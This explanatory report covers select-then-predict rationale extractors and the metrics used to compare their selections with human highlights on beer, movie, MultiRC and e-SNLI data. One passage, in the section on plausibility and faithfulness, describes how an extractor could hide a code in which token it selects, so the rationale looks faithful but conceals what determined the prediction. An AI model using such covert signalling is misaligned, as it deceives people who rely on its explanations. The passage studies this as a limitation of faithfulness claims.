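# How closely rationale extractors trained without highlights agree with human-highlighted evidence

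## Models that select text before predicting, and the highlights they are compared with

In text classification, a rationale is the part of a text that its label is based on. Suppose a program estimates from a beer review how many stars the reviewer gave for smell. If it bases a high estimate on the words "excellent aroma", those words are its rationale. Annotators can also supply rationales when researchers give them a text and its label and ask them to highlight the evidence.

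In a select-then-predict model, an extractor selects a small share of the words and a predictor produces the label from those words alone, so the selected words serve as the model's rationale. Researchers can train both parts on labelled texts without human highlights, then compare the extractor's selections with the passages that people marked. They call such an extractor unsupervised, although the classification task still has labels. The training objective does not require the extractor's selections to match the human highlights.

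### The mask and its cost

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) sets out the design that most later work builds on. The extractor computes a probability of selecting each word in a review x. Sampling from these probabilities gives a mask z, which has a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor receives only the selected words and outputs a rating, rescaled from 0–5 stars to a number between 0 and 1. In the simpler version of the extractor, the draws are independent given the text. In the recurrent version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. For a review that gave five stars for look, the extractor should select something like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

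Each mask has a cost, where y is the rating that the reviewer really gave:

cost(z, x, y) = L(z, x, y) + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term, L, is the squared difference between y and the rating predicted from the selected words, so it is low when those words are enough to predict y well. The second term counts the selected words, so it favours short selections. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) points out that without this term the extractor could select every word, and the model would then be an ordinary classifier. The third term counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

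Three adjacent words in the middle of a review produce two switches, while three isolated words produce six. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, with λ₂ at twice λ₁. At the lowest setting, the phrase adds a penalty of 0.0014 and the three scattered words add 0.0030. These penalties are small, but so is the prediction error (a network that read the full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087). Selecting a phrase lowers the total only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty it adds.

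This formula does not include human highlights. Two masks with the same number of selected words, the same number of switches and the same prediction error have the same loss, even if one matches the highlights and the other misses them entirely. Lei and colleagues required rationales to be interpretable as well as sufficient, but they assumed that short selections are interpretable and optimised for shortness. Any agreement with people therefore depends on the words they regard as evidence also being a short selection, with few switches, that predicts the label well. That is a reasonable assumption for beer reviews, but it may not hold.

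### Training through a hard choice

Training minimises the expected loss over all the masks that the extractor might draw. Computing this exactly would mean running the predictor on every possible mask. A text of n words has 2ⁿ masks, which is more than 10⁴³ for a beer review of average length (144.9 words). Training also relies on following a gradient, which measures how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, but no gradient passes through a mask digit that jumps from 0 to 1.

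Lei and colleagues therefore sample, with a method in the style of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It rests on an identity for the gradient with respect to the extractor's parameters:

∇ E[cost(z, x, y)] = E[cost(z, x, y) · ∇ log p(z | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so the procedure estimates it by drawing a few masks from the extractor, running the predictor on each and computing the losses. It then lowers the probability of each drawn mask in proportion to its loss. Because the probabilities must still sum to one, this shifts probability from high-loss masks to low-loss ones. The predictor's gradient is easier to obtain because the loss depends directly on the predictor's parameters. Estimates from so few masks are noisy, and Lei and colleagues suggest adding variance-reduction techniques to make training more stable.

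The extractor and predictor learn at the same time. Training scores the extractor's masks with the current predictor, which has learned only from text the extractor selected. Each part therefore adapts to the other's behavior, including its flaws.

Bastings and colleagues avoid REINFORCE by drawing each entry of the mask from the HardKuma distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and puts positive probability on exactly 0 and on exactly 1. Each draw is an almost everywhere differentiable function of the extractor's outputs and a uniform random number, so the gradient can pass through the mask.

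Bastings and colleagues also specify a target selection rate, the share of the text that the extractor selects, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty weight to meet it. Lei and colleagues tuned their penalty weight, λ₁, by hand until the rationales were neither too long nor too short.

These papers use "encoder" for different parts of the model. Lei and colleagues call the part that selects text the "generator" and the part that makes the prediction the "encoder". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets with human highlights, call the selecting part the "encoder" and the predicting part the "decoder". To avoid confusion, this report calls the selecting part the "extractor" and the predicting part the "predictor".

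### Plausibility and faithfulness

A rationale can convince a reader even if it had little to do with the prediction, so DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people, and researchers usually measure it as overlap with human highlights. Faithfulness is how well a rationale shows what the model used. Chiang and Lee define plausibility slightly differently in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), as how useful the explanation is to people, but they also measure it against human annotations.

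An attention mechanism gives every word a weight, so the model can still use the words left out when only the heavily weighted ones are presented as its explanation. In tests by DeYoung and colleagues, attention weights tended to agree with human highlights better than two other scoring methods did, but deleting the top-weighted words usually changed the prediction less than deleting the words those methods scored highest.

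A select-then-predict model passes only the selected words to its predictor, so the selection is a complete record of the predictor's input. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat these models as inherently faithful, assuming that the selector and predictor are independent networks. For these models, they report only agreement with human highlights.

That guarantee covers only the predictor, because the extractor reads the whole text. In the design of Lei and colleagues, a network that processes the review in both directions gives the probability of selecting each word, so the choice of one word can depend on any other, including words that the predictor never receives. For example, an extractor could select the noun "aroma" when the reviewer liked the smell and a comma from the same sentence when the reviewer did not. The predictor could learn this code and rate every review correctly. The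 selection would accurately record what the predictor read, but it would not show which adjectives determined the rating. It would even appear to agree with human highlights of the smell sentence, since both the noun and the comma are in that sentence.

### What the annotators marked

The human highlights come from annotators of beer reviews, reading-comprehension passages, sentence pairs and film reviews, who followed different instructions and marked units ranging from one word to several sentences.

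**Beer reviews.** The website BeerAdvocate lets users rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel, and give it an overall score. In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) wanted to identify which of these aspects each sentence of a review discusses. They hired two people who could answer questions about beer to each label the sentences of the same 1,000 reviews. In one sample review, a sentence that begins "Excellent aroma of dark fruit, plum, raisin" is about smell, and "Medium thick body with low carbonation" is about feel. The smell sentence contains 17 of the review's 64 words.

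The labels therefore record the topic of each sentence. The annotators were not asked which words justified the star ratings, so a neutral description of the foam counts as evidence for look just as much as praise does. Four years later, Lei and colleagues used these labels as a test set of 994 reviews, noting that their model selects words while the annotation covers whole sentences. McAuley and colleagues gave each sentence a single aspect or marked it as ambiguous or irrelevant, but Lei and colleagues write of the same labels that a sentence may have several aspects. Under a strict one-aspect rule, a sentence about both smell and taste counts for only one of them.

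For training, Lei and colleagues started from about 1.5 million reviews with ratings but no highlights. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, which could interfere with learning about a single aspect. So for each aspect they selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews whose ratings were less correlated.

*Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) introduced **MultiRC**, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions need more than one sentence of the passage. For example, answering "What do human children learn by playing games and sports?" requires one sentence stating that games and sports can help children learn to follow rules, and the next, which adds that they also learn to work together. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions also listed the sentences needed to answer them, and the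 researchers dropped questions that needed fewer than two or more than four. Other workers then checked that no question could be answered from a single listed sentence.

DeYoung and colleagues turned each pair of question and candidate answer into an example labeled true or false. The highlights belong to the question, so the same sentences count as evidence whether the candidate is correct or wrong.

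**e-SNLI.** Each input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, labelled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to highlight the words they considered essential for the given label and then write an explanation using those words. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the explanation is based on the conflict between holding a stick and being empty-handed.

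The highlighting rules differ by label. An entailment pair needs at least one highlighted word in the premise, and a contradiction needs at least one in each sentence. For a neutral pair, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), workers had to highlight at least one word in the hypothesis and were not allowed to highlight any in the premise. Camburu and colleagues imposed this restriction to keep workers from confusing the premise with the hypothesis. In one neutral example, the premise describes a child in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis has a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker's explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." It cites four words, but the worker could not highlight "child" or "woman" because they come from the premise. If a model selects "woman" there, the overlap score counts it as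 an error even though the annotator used the word in the explanation.

For *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) added highlights to 1,800 of 2,000 movie reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Their guidelines asked annotators to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting", or not to see it, such as "don't go see this movie". Annotators did not need to "go out of your way to mark everything" and could skim plot summaries. One of the researchers marked all 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.55 highlights per review.

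These highlights are meant to be sufficient, which means they support the label convincingly but may leave other evidence unmarked. Comprehensive highlights mark all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues later collected comprehensive highlights for some of the reviews. Highlights cover 7.45% of the text in the ordinary validation set and 19.1% in 50 validation reviews with comprehensive highlights.

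The table's average lengths and shares of marked text come from DeYoung and colleagues, except those for the beer reviews, which are not part of ERASER.

| Dataset | Training examples | Average length | Unit marked | Share of text marked (training set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 80,000–90,000 per aspect, including development data | 144.9 words | Sentences about the aspect | No highlights in training data |
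| MultiRC | 24,029 | 302.5 tokens | Sentences needed for the question | 17.4% |
| e-SNLI | 549,309 | 16.0 tokens per document | Words | 27.3% |
| Movie reviews | 1,600 | 774.1 tokens | Phrases and longer spans | 9.35% |

The 16-token length in the e-SNLI row is for a single premise or hypothesis, not a pair, because ERASER stores the two as separate documents. The training set has about two highlights per pair, each a little under two tokens long. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) gives a lower share of highlighted words, 18%, using only entailment and contradiction pairs. The counting method may explain the gap. DeYoung and colleagues give the share for each "relevant document", which would raise the percentage if it leaves out sentences without highlights, such as the premise of every neutral pair.

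How much text people mark also depends on the instructions. Chiang and Lee had crowdworkers mark important words in 100 short film-review texts and 100 commonsense questions under several sets of instructions. Workers who first saw examples of long highlighted phrases marked more text than those whose examples highlighted only the key words. Workers asked to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the label produced the shortest highlights. The guidelines of Zaidan and colleagues are public, but Chiang and Lee found no precise instructions for the highlights that DeYoung and colleagues added to ERASER's test sets.

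## How overlap with human highlights is scored

Suppose a text has 20 tokens (words and punctuation marks). An annotator marked tokens 4 to 9 as evidence, and an extractor selected tokens 4 to 6 and token 15, so their selections share three tokens. The extractor's F1 score is 0, 0.6 or 0.67, depending on the formula.

### Counting tokens

Let M be the set of tokens the model selected and H the set people marked. Vertical bars denote the number of tokens in a set, and M ∩ H is the set of tokens in both.

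precision = |M ∩ H| / |M| = 3/4 = 0.75

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H| = 3/6 = 0.5

Precision is the share of the selection that people also marked, and recall is the share of the human highlights that the model found. Token F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does:

token F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2|M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|) = 6/10 = 0.6

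Token F1 does not depend on where the errors occur. If a highlight ends at token 9, wrongly selecting token 15 lowers the score as much as wrongly selecting token 10.

### Counting spans

Researchers could instead ask whether the model found the same phrases. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matches too harsh, because one extra token destroys the match but usually leaves the meaning alone. They borrowed intersection-over-union (IOU) from computer vision. For two spans a and b, it is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that at least one of them covers:

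IOU(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

For IOU F1, a selected span counts as correct if its IOU with some human span passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Precision and recall are then calculated over spans instead of tokens. In the example, the model has two spans (tokens 4 to 6, and token 15) and the annotator has one. The longer model span covers three of the highlight's six tokens and nothing else, so its IOU is exactly 0.5. Token 15 is outside the highlight, so its IOU is 0. If an IOU of exactly 0.5 passes, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/1 and IOU F1 is 0.67. Otherwise, IOU F1 is 0.

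DeYoung and colleagues require an overlap of more than 0.5, so an overlap of exactly 0.5 scores 0. *FiD-Ex* (2020), which trains text-generating models to output rationales, applies the same rule. *EXTRACT* (2016), a paper on finding events in sensor data, accepts an IOU equal to the threshold.

Such ties are rare when the evidence consists of whole sentences. In ERASER's validation sets, the average piece of evidence is 22.8 tokens long for MultiRC but only 1.6 for e-SNLI. Selecting only one word of a two-word highlight gives an IOU of exactly 0.5, so on e-SNLI, whether a tie counts as a match could change the score considerably. The scoring code may use either > or ≥, and the paper's description may not match it.

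The strict rule prevents a selected span from matching more than one human highlight, provided that the highlights do not overlap. If the span has an IOU above 0.5 with a highlight, more than half of the span lies inside that highlight, so it cannot match another. If an IOU of exactly 0.5 also counted, a model that selected tokens 4 to 9 would match both highlights where an annotator had separately marked 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. *EXTRACT* avoids double counting by putting each span in at most one pair.

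IOU F1 is very sensitive to gaps. Suppose people highlight tokens 4 to 9 and the extractor selects all of them except token 6. Token F1 is 0.91, but the gap splits the selection into two spans with IOUs of 0.33 and 0.5, so IOU F1 under the strict rule is 0. IOU F1 can also be much higher than token F1, because every span counts once whatever its length. If people highlight five separate words and one ten-word phrase, a model that finds only the five words has a token F1 of 0.5 and an IOU F1 of 0.91.

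Some work uses the name for a different calculation. ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations of text classifiers, computes one IOU over all the selected tokens with no threshold, which gives 3/7, or 0.43, for the first example. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, describes a 50% threshold in its main text, but its appendix gives the formula 2 · IOU / (1 + IOU) over whole sets of tokens, which is algebraically the same as token F1. But the paper reports different values for the two scores, so the formula cannot fully describe what was computed.

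### Scoring a ranking

Token F1 and IOU F1 suit hard selections, where each token is either selected or not. For methods that give every token a soft score, such as attention weights, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall for the tokens scoring above a threshold, as the threshold falls.

Say a model ranks ten tokens and the three that people marked come out at ranks 1, 3 and 6. A common way to compute the area, average precision, takes the precision at each of those ranks and averages:

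average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

ferret joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.68 for the same ranking.

A common rule of thumb puts chance at the share of tokens that people marked, here 0.3. That works for long texts but is too low for short ones. If N tokens are in random order and people marked R of them, the expected value is

chance average precision = [h + (N − h)(R − 1)/(N − 1)] / N, where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

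If three of a text's ten tokens are marked, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.45. This is higher than the marked share of 0.3 because marked tokens that land near the top by luck contribute high precision values, up to 1 at rank 1. In a long text, such luck affects the score much less, and the expected score approaches the marked share.

DeYoung and colleagues also measured chance agreement directly, by giving tokens random scores. On MultiRC's long passages, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.186, and people had marked 18.5% of the text. On e-SNLI's short sentences, the figures were 0.357 and 25.6%. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, random scores reached 0.594, although people had marked only 27.1% of the text. Short texts can't fully explain that result, since the formula gives about 0.35. Attention weights scored barely above random on CoS-E, at 0.606, which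 would look like strong agreement if reported alone.

AUPRC is a poor fit for hard selections because a mask doesn't rank the tokens inside it or outside it. The selection in the 20-token example gives one real point on the precision-recall curve, and selecting all the tokens gives another. Average precision gives an area of 0.525, while connecting the points with straight lines gives 0.70. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinated passages, uses token F1 as its main score partly because several of the systems it tests output spans without comparable scores.

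Researchers could rank tokens by the probabilities that Lei and colleagues' extractor uses to sample its mask, but the AUPRC would then evaluate those probabilities, not the text the predictor receives.

Researchers can also turn soft scores into a hard selection by keeping the k highest-scoring tokens. If k is the number of tokens that people marked in that text, precision, recall and F1 are equal. In the ten-token ranking, the top three include two marked tokens, so all three scores are 0.67. But this choice of k gives the method the length of the human rationale, which an extractor has to predict. For their faithfulness tests, DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset.

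### Chance and select-everything baselines

Token F1 has a chance level too. Suppose people marked a share b of the text and the extractor selects a share s at random. On average, a share b of the selection will be correct by luck, and the selection will include a share s of the highlights. Precision is therefore about b and recall about s, which gives

random token F1 ≈ 2bs / (b + s)

In the 20-token example, b is 0.3 and s is 0.2, so random selection scores 0.24 on average. The value rises with s. It equals b when the extractor selects as much as people marked, and it is highest when the extractor selects the whole text:

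select-everything token F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

In the example, selecting everything scores 0.46. This takes no skill, but it is a harder baseline to beat than 0.24, and it makes a score of 0.6 look less impressive.

The table applies these formulas to DeYoung and colleagues' figures for the share of text marked as evidence in ERASER's validation sets. The F1 values are approximate calculations, not measured scores.

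| Validation highlights | Share marked | Random, selecting 10% | Random, selecting the marked share | Selecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 25.6% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| MultiRC | 18.5% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Movie reviews, comprehensive | 19.1% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Movie reviews, ordinary | 7.45% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The e-SNLI row is the least certain. With the lower share of 18% from *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, selecting everything would score about 0.31. The share marked also varies between texts, and because 2b/(1 + b) flattens as b grows, averaging F1 over texts gives a somewhat lower score than applying the formula to the average share.

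Selecting everything creates one span as long as the text, which matches a highlight under IOU F1 only if that highlight covers more than half the text. In the 20-token example, the span's IOU is 0.3, so IOU F1 is 0. Because IOU F1 penalizes selecting everything in such cases, there is good reason to report both scores, even though IOU F1 is so sensitive to gaps.

### Short selections

The training objective of a select-then-predict model favours short selections, which limits recall. If the model selects a share s of the tokens and people highlighted a larger share b, its recall cannot exceed s/b. Its token F1 is then at most 2s/(s + b), even if people highlighted every token it selected.

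On MultiRC, an extractor that selects 5% of the passage can reach a recall of at most 0.27 and a token F1 of at most 0.43. If an extractor selects a fraction s of the passage and humans highlighted a fraction b, a selection containing only highlighted tokens has the same F1 as selecting the whole passage when s = b². For MultiRC this is 3.4% of the passage, or about ten tokens. An extractor that selects fewer tokens than that gets a lower F1 than one that selects the entire passage, even if humans highlighted every token it selects.

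Precision has no such limit. A single correct word gives a precision of 1, so precision alone flatters short selections.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, encountered the recall limit with models that select whole sentences. Every MultiRC question needs at least two evidence sentences, so a model that selects only one cannot have a recall above 0.5. Based on the number of evidence sentences per question in the training data, a one-sentence model that always chose correctly would average a recall of about 0.45 and an F1 of about 0.61.

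A model trained with human highlights to select one sentence had a precision of 74.3% and a recall of 33.5%. A version that could select two sentences had a precision of 65.8% and a recall of 42.3%. The one-sentence model is better on precision, but the two-sentence model has a higher F1, at 51.4% compared with 46.1%.

Short rationales score worse when the human highlights are broad. In the sample beer review from McAuley and colleagues, the sentence about smell contains 17 of the 64 words. If that sentence is the highlight, an extractor that selected only "Excellent aroma" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/17 and a token F1 of 0.21. Selecting the whole review, including the parts about taste and feel, would score 0.42. Most readers would accept the two words as the reason for a high smell rating, so the low F1 reflects the difference in length more than any disagreement about the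 evidence.

### Evidence that nobody marked

When highlights are sufficient but not comprehensive, a model can lose points for selecting evidence the annotator left out. Suppose that in the 20-token text, tokens 14 to 16 also support the label but the annotator did not mark them. The model's choice of token 15 then counts as an error. If a more thorough annotator adds tokens 14 to 16, precision rises from 0.75 to 1, because everything the model selected is now highlighted. Recall falls from 0.5 to 0.44, because the model selected only one of the three added tokens. These changes largely offset each other, so token F1 rises only from 0.6 to 0.62.

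DeYoung and colleagues point out that recall is a noisy measure of how much of the evidence a model found unless the highlights are comprehensive. The baseline also depends on which highlights are used. For movie reviews, selecting everything scores about 0.14 against the ordinary highlights and 0.32 against the comprehensive ones, so a score of 0.3 would be well above the baseline in the first case and slightly below it in the second.

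Sometimes any one of several pieces of evidence in a text is enough. Glockner and colleagues give an example from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, in which either of two sentences supports the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. The first states that she married four times, and the second says that three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. A model that selects only the first sentence has a recall of 0.5 if both are required, but 1 if its selection is compared with the closest single rationale. Glockner and colleagues chose the second method because they wanted to know whether a model had found enough evidence, even if it had not found all of it. They also counted sentences instead of tokens, so that a long sentence would not weigh more than a short one.

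### Averaging over texts

There are two common ways to combine thousands of texts into one dataset score, and ferret offers both. Per-document averaging computes F1 for each text and takes the mean. Pooling adds up the selected, marked and shared tokens over all texts and computes F1 once from the totals.

Token F1 can be averaged across documents or computed once from pooled token counts, and the two methods can give different scores. In a 20-token text where people marked 6 tokens, the model selected 4 and they share 3, token F1 is 0.6. In a long review where people marked 60 tokens, the model selected 40 and they share 10, it is 0.2. The per-document average is 0.4, but the pooled score is 2 · 13 / (44 + 66), or 0.24, because the long review supplies most of the marked and selected tokens. Pooling therefore favours models that do well on long, heavily marked texts.

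Averaging F1 over texts can give a quite different result from calculating it from average precision and recall. Suppose a model has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 on one text, and the reverse on another. Its F1 is 0.33 on both, so its average F1 is 0.33. But its average precision and recall are both 0.6, which give an F1 of 0.6. Readers may therefore be unable to reproduce the F1 in a results table from the precision and recall printed beside it.

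*SHAM-Bench* notes that F1 and IOU are monotonic functions of each other for a fixed pair of token sets, and expects them to produce similar rankings. They must rank any two selections on a single text the same way, but their averages over several texts can rank models differently. For example, a model with a token F1 of 1 on one text and 0 on another has a mean F1 and a mean IOU of 0.5. A model with an F1 of 0.6 on both texts has a higher mean F1 (0.6) but a lower mean IOU (0.43).

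Precision involves dividing by zero when the extractor selects nothing, and recall does when a text has no human highlights, so these cases need a separate scoring rule. In e-SNLI, the premise of every neutral pair has no highlights, so it needs this rule if the scorer treats premise and hypothesis as separate texts.

### How closely the scores track one another

Muscato and colleagues measured the correlations across models on two hate-speech datasets, HateXplain (English posts from Twitter and Gab) and HateBRXplain (Portuguese comments from Instagram). Their models use attention weights as rationales, and most learned from human highlights, so they are not unsupervised extractors. The comparison still gives some idea of how much the choice of score matters in practice.

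| Pair of scores | Correlation on HateXplain | Correlation on HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| IOU F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Token F1 and AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| IOU F1 and AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The two scores for hard selections mostly rise and fall together, but AUPRC can rank configurations very differently. One configuration had the fourth-highest AUPRC of the ten on HateXplain (0.745) but the second-lowest IOU F1 (0.141). Another had the lowest AUPRC (0.239) and a mid-range IOU F1 (0.495).

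These correlations come from only about ten configurations per dataset, so their exact values are not very reliable. With ten data points, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. IOU F1 and token F1 compare the model with the tokens that a majority of annotators marked, whereas AUPRC in this study uses graded values that reflect how many annotators marked each token. Disagreement among annotators may therefore explain some of the gap between AUPRC and the other two scores.

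## How far annotators agree, and whether their highlights are enough for a model

An overlap score compares an extractor with highlights that one person or a few people made, and other people might have marked the same text differently. DeYoung and colleagues measured how far people agreed on six of ERASER's seven datasets. Besides token F1, they report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

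κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which two people agree, either because both marked the token or because neither did. pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of marks but placed them at random. In the 20-token example, the two selections agree on 16 tokens, so pₒ is 0.8. With pₑ at 0.62, κ is 0.47, compared with a token F1 of 0.6.

| Dataset | κ | F1 | Precision | Recall | Annotators per text | Texts |
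|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 2 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 2 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 3 | 9,807 |

DeYoung and colleagues call the agreement between annotators substantial or better. But they did not make the same comparison for every dataset, so similar values of κ do not necessarily indicate similar levels of agreement.

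### Agreement with a majority of two or three

For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of three crowdworkers with the majority vote of all three. Each worker's own marks therefore helped to decide the standard, which raises the score. If three people each marked a random quarter of a long text, any two of them would have a token F1 of 0.25 and a κ of 0. Comparing one of them with the majority gives higher scores. A token that this person marked enters the majority if at least one of the other two also marked it, which happens 44% of the time, so precision is 0.44. Recall is 0.70, F1 is 0.54 and κ is 0.43, even though all the marks are random. The e-SNLI workers did much better than that, but the baseline for their F1 is nearer 0.54 than 0.25.

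Each movie review had only two annotators, so if a majority means more than half, the majority highlights contain only the tokens that both people marked. Each annotator has marked all of these, so recall is 1 unless the two have no tokens in common. The recall that DeYoung and colleagues report, with a mean of 0.989 and a standard deviation of 0.102, fits this closely. If recall were 1 for 95 reviews and 0 for one, the mean would be 0.990 and the standard deviation 0.102.

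Recall is then almost useless as a measure of agreement, but the precision of 0.693 is informative. On average, the second annotator had also marked 69% of what the first one marked. Comparing the two annotators directly would give a token F1 of at most about 0.69, because that F1 is the harmonic mean of their two precisions.

DeYoung and colleagues do not state how they treated tokens that only one of the two annotators marked. If they counted these tokens as part of the majority and used the individual's highlights as the reference, recall would again be close to 1 and the direct F1 would be at most about 0.56. Under either reading, the two annotators agreed less than 0.799 suggests.

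The MultiRC comparison does not have this problem. Members of the research team highlighted a sample of texts, and DeYoung and colleagues compared their highlights with those already in the dataset. The F1 of 0.749 is the lowest of the three but probably the easiest to interpret. Its standard deviation is 0.265, so agreement was near perfect on some questions and poor on others. If the existing highlights served as the reference, the team found 91% of the marked text and also marked a good deal that the original crowdworkers had not. That would be unsurprising, because Khashabi and colleagues collected the highlights to check that each question needs several sentences, and later researchers reused them as explanations, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) point out in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets with human explanations.

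Muscato and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but compares annotators with one another instead of with their own majority. Alpha for highlights is 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain. Hate speech is more subjective than entailment, so the different formula can't be the only reason these values are lower.

The ERASER figures are still a useful reference point, since an extractor with a token F1 of 0.3 on MultiRC falls far short of a second person. But they are not strict ceilings, because a model can match a majority vote better than any one annotator does if it avoids that annotator's mistakes. The movie figure also doesn't describe most of the dataset's highlights. It comes from two people who tried to mark all the evidence, whereas one researcher marked the original reviews under looser instructions.

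### Careless workers and different instructions

High agreement requires annotators who read the text, and crowdsourcing does not guarantee that. Chiang and Lee recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and varied the required approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. They warned workers that they would reject any submission without a highlighted word. Even so, about 17% of the submissions on commonsense questions were empty when the required rate was 80%, compared with about 1.7% at 95%. At every required rate, some workers highlighted only the first word or random function words and punctuation. Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand after a trial round. For e-SNLI and MultiRC, they found no published account of the workers' qualifications or pay.

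Even careful workers need to be told what counts as important. On short texts from film reviews, Chiang and Lee's workers marked 45% of the words after seeing examples of long phrases, but only 21% when asked for words whose removal would lower their confidence. Asking about removal also produced the highest agreement between workers. Giving examples did not increase agreement.

These differences can change which method agrees better with human highlights. Using the same model and texts throughout, Chiang and Lee compared each set of highlights with two methods that score words by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Against the 21% highlights, Integrated Gradients had a κ of 0.47 and the plain gradient 0.42. Against the 45% highlights, the plain gradient had the higher κ, 0.41 compared with 0.34 for Integrated Gradients.

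According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the average e-SNLI worker wrote 860 explanations, and models can learn the habits of individual annotators when the pool is this small. An extractor trained on the highlights can pick up these habits, but one trained without highlights is never exposed to them. Some of the gap between the two extractors' agreement with human highlights may therefore come from annotators' style.

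### Enough evidence and all the evidence

Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer won't "waste any more words on it". The first phrase alone is sufficient, while comprehensive highlights would include both. An extractor that selects only the second phrase scores 0 against highlights that contain only the first.

To get comprehensive highlights for movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers, who spent about five minutes on each review. Highlights cover 19.1% of the text in the 50 validation reviews with comprehensive highlights, compared with 9.35% of the ordinary training text. These reviews have about 12 highlighted spans each, averaging 12.8 tokens, compared with about 8 spans averaging 6.6 tokens in the ordinary validation set. The reviews and annotators also differ, so the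 change in instructions may not explain the whole increase.

The difference is large enough to limit agreement even between people who agree about what counts as evidence. If one person marked 7.45% of a review, the ordinary validation share, and all those tokens were among the 19.1% that a comprehensive annotator marked, their token F1 would be only 0.56.

Researchers disagree about which datasets have comprehensive highlights. DeYoung and colleagues list e-SNLI and FEVER as more or less comprehensive by default. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expected e-SNLI's highlights to be comprehensive, but not FEVER's. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that e-SNLI's are not comprehensive, because workers could not highlight the premise of a neutral pair and needed only one piece of evidence for some labels. They conclude that researchers should not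 infer comprehensiveness from a general description of how a dataset was made.

They also doubt that highlights can justify a neutral label. For example, one premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts", and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The label is neutral because the premise does not mention running. A worker can highlight "running on the sidewalk", but a reader who sees only those words cannot tell that the premise lacks them.

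### Giving a model only the highlights

If highlights are sufficient for people, are they sufficient for a classifier? Carton and colleagues tested this in 2020 on movie reviews, MultiRC, e-SNLI, FEVER and two further datasets, SST (short film-review texts) and WikiAttack (Wikipedia comments, some containing personal attacks). They trained four kinds of classifier on full texts, then ran each one on the highlights alone and on the text with the highlights deleted. If ŷ is the label that the model predicts from the full text x, and p is the probability it assigns to that label, the two scores are

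sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | highlights only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without highlights))

A model that gives its label a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.70 on the highlights and 0.60 on the rest of the text has a sufficiency of 0.75 and a comprehensiveness of 0.35. Both scores would be 1 if the highlights contained everything the model needed and deleting them removed all its confidence.

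RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was the most accurate classifier, but human highlights were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. With RoBERTa, the highlights' sufficiency was 0.85 on MultiRC and 0.77 on e-SNLI, and their comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 across all six.

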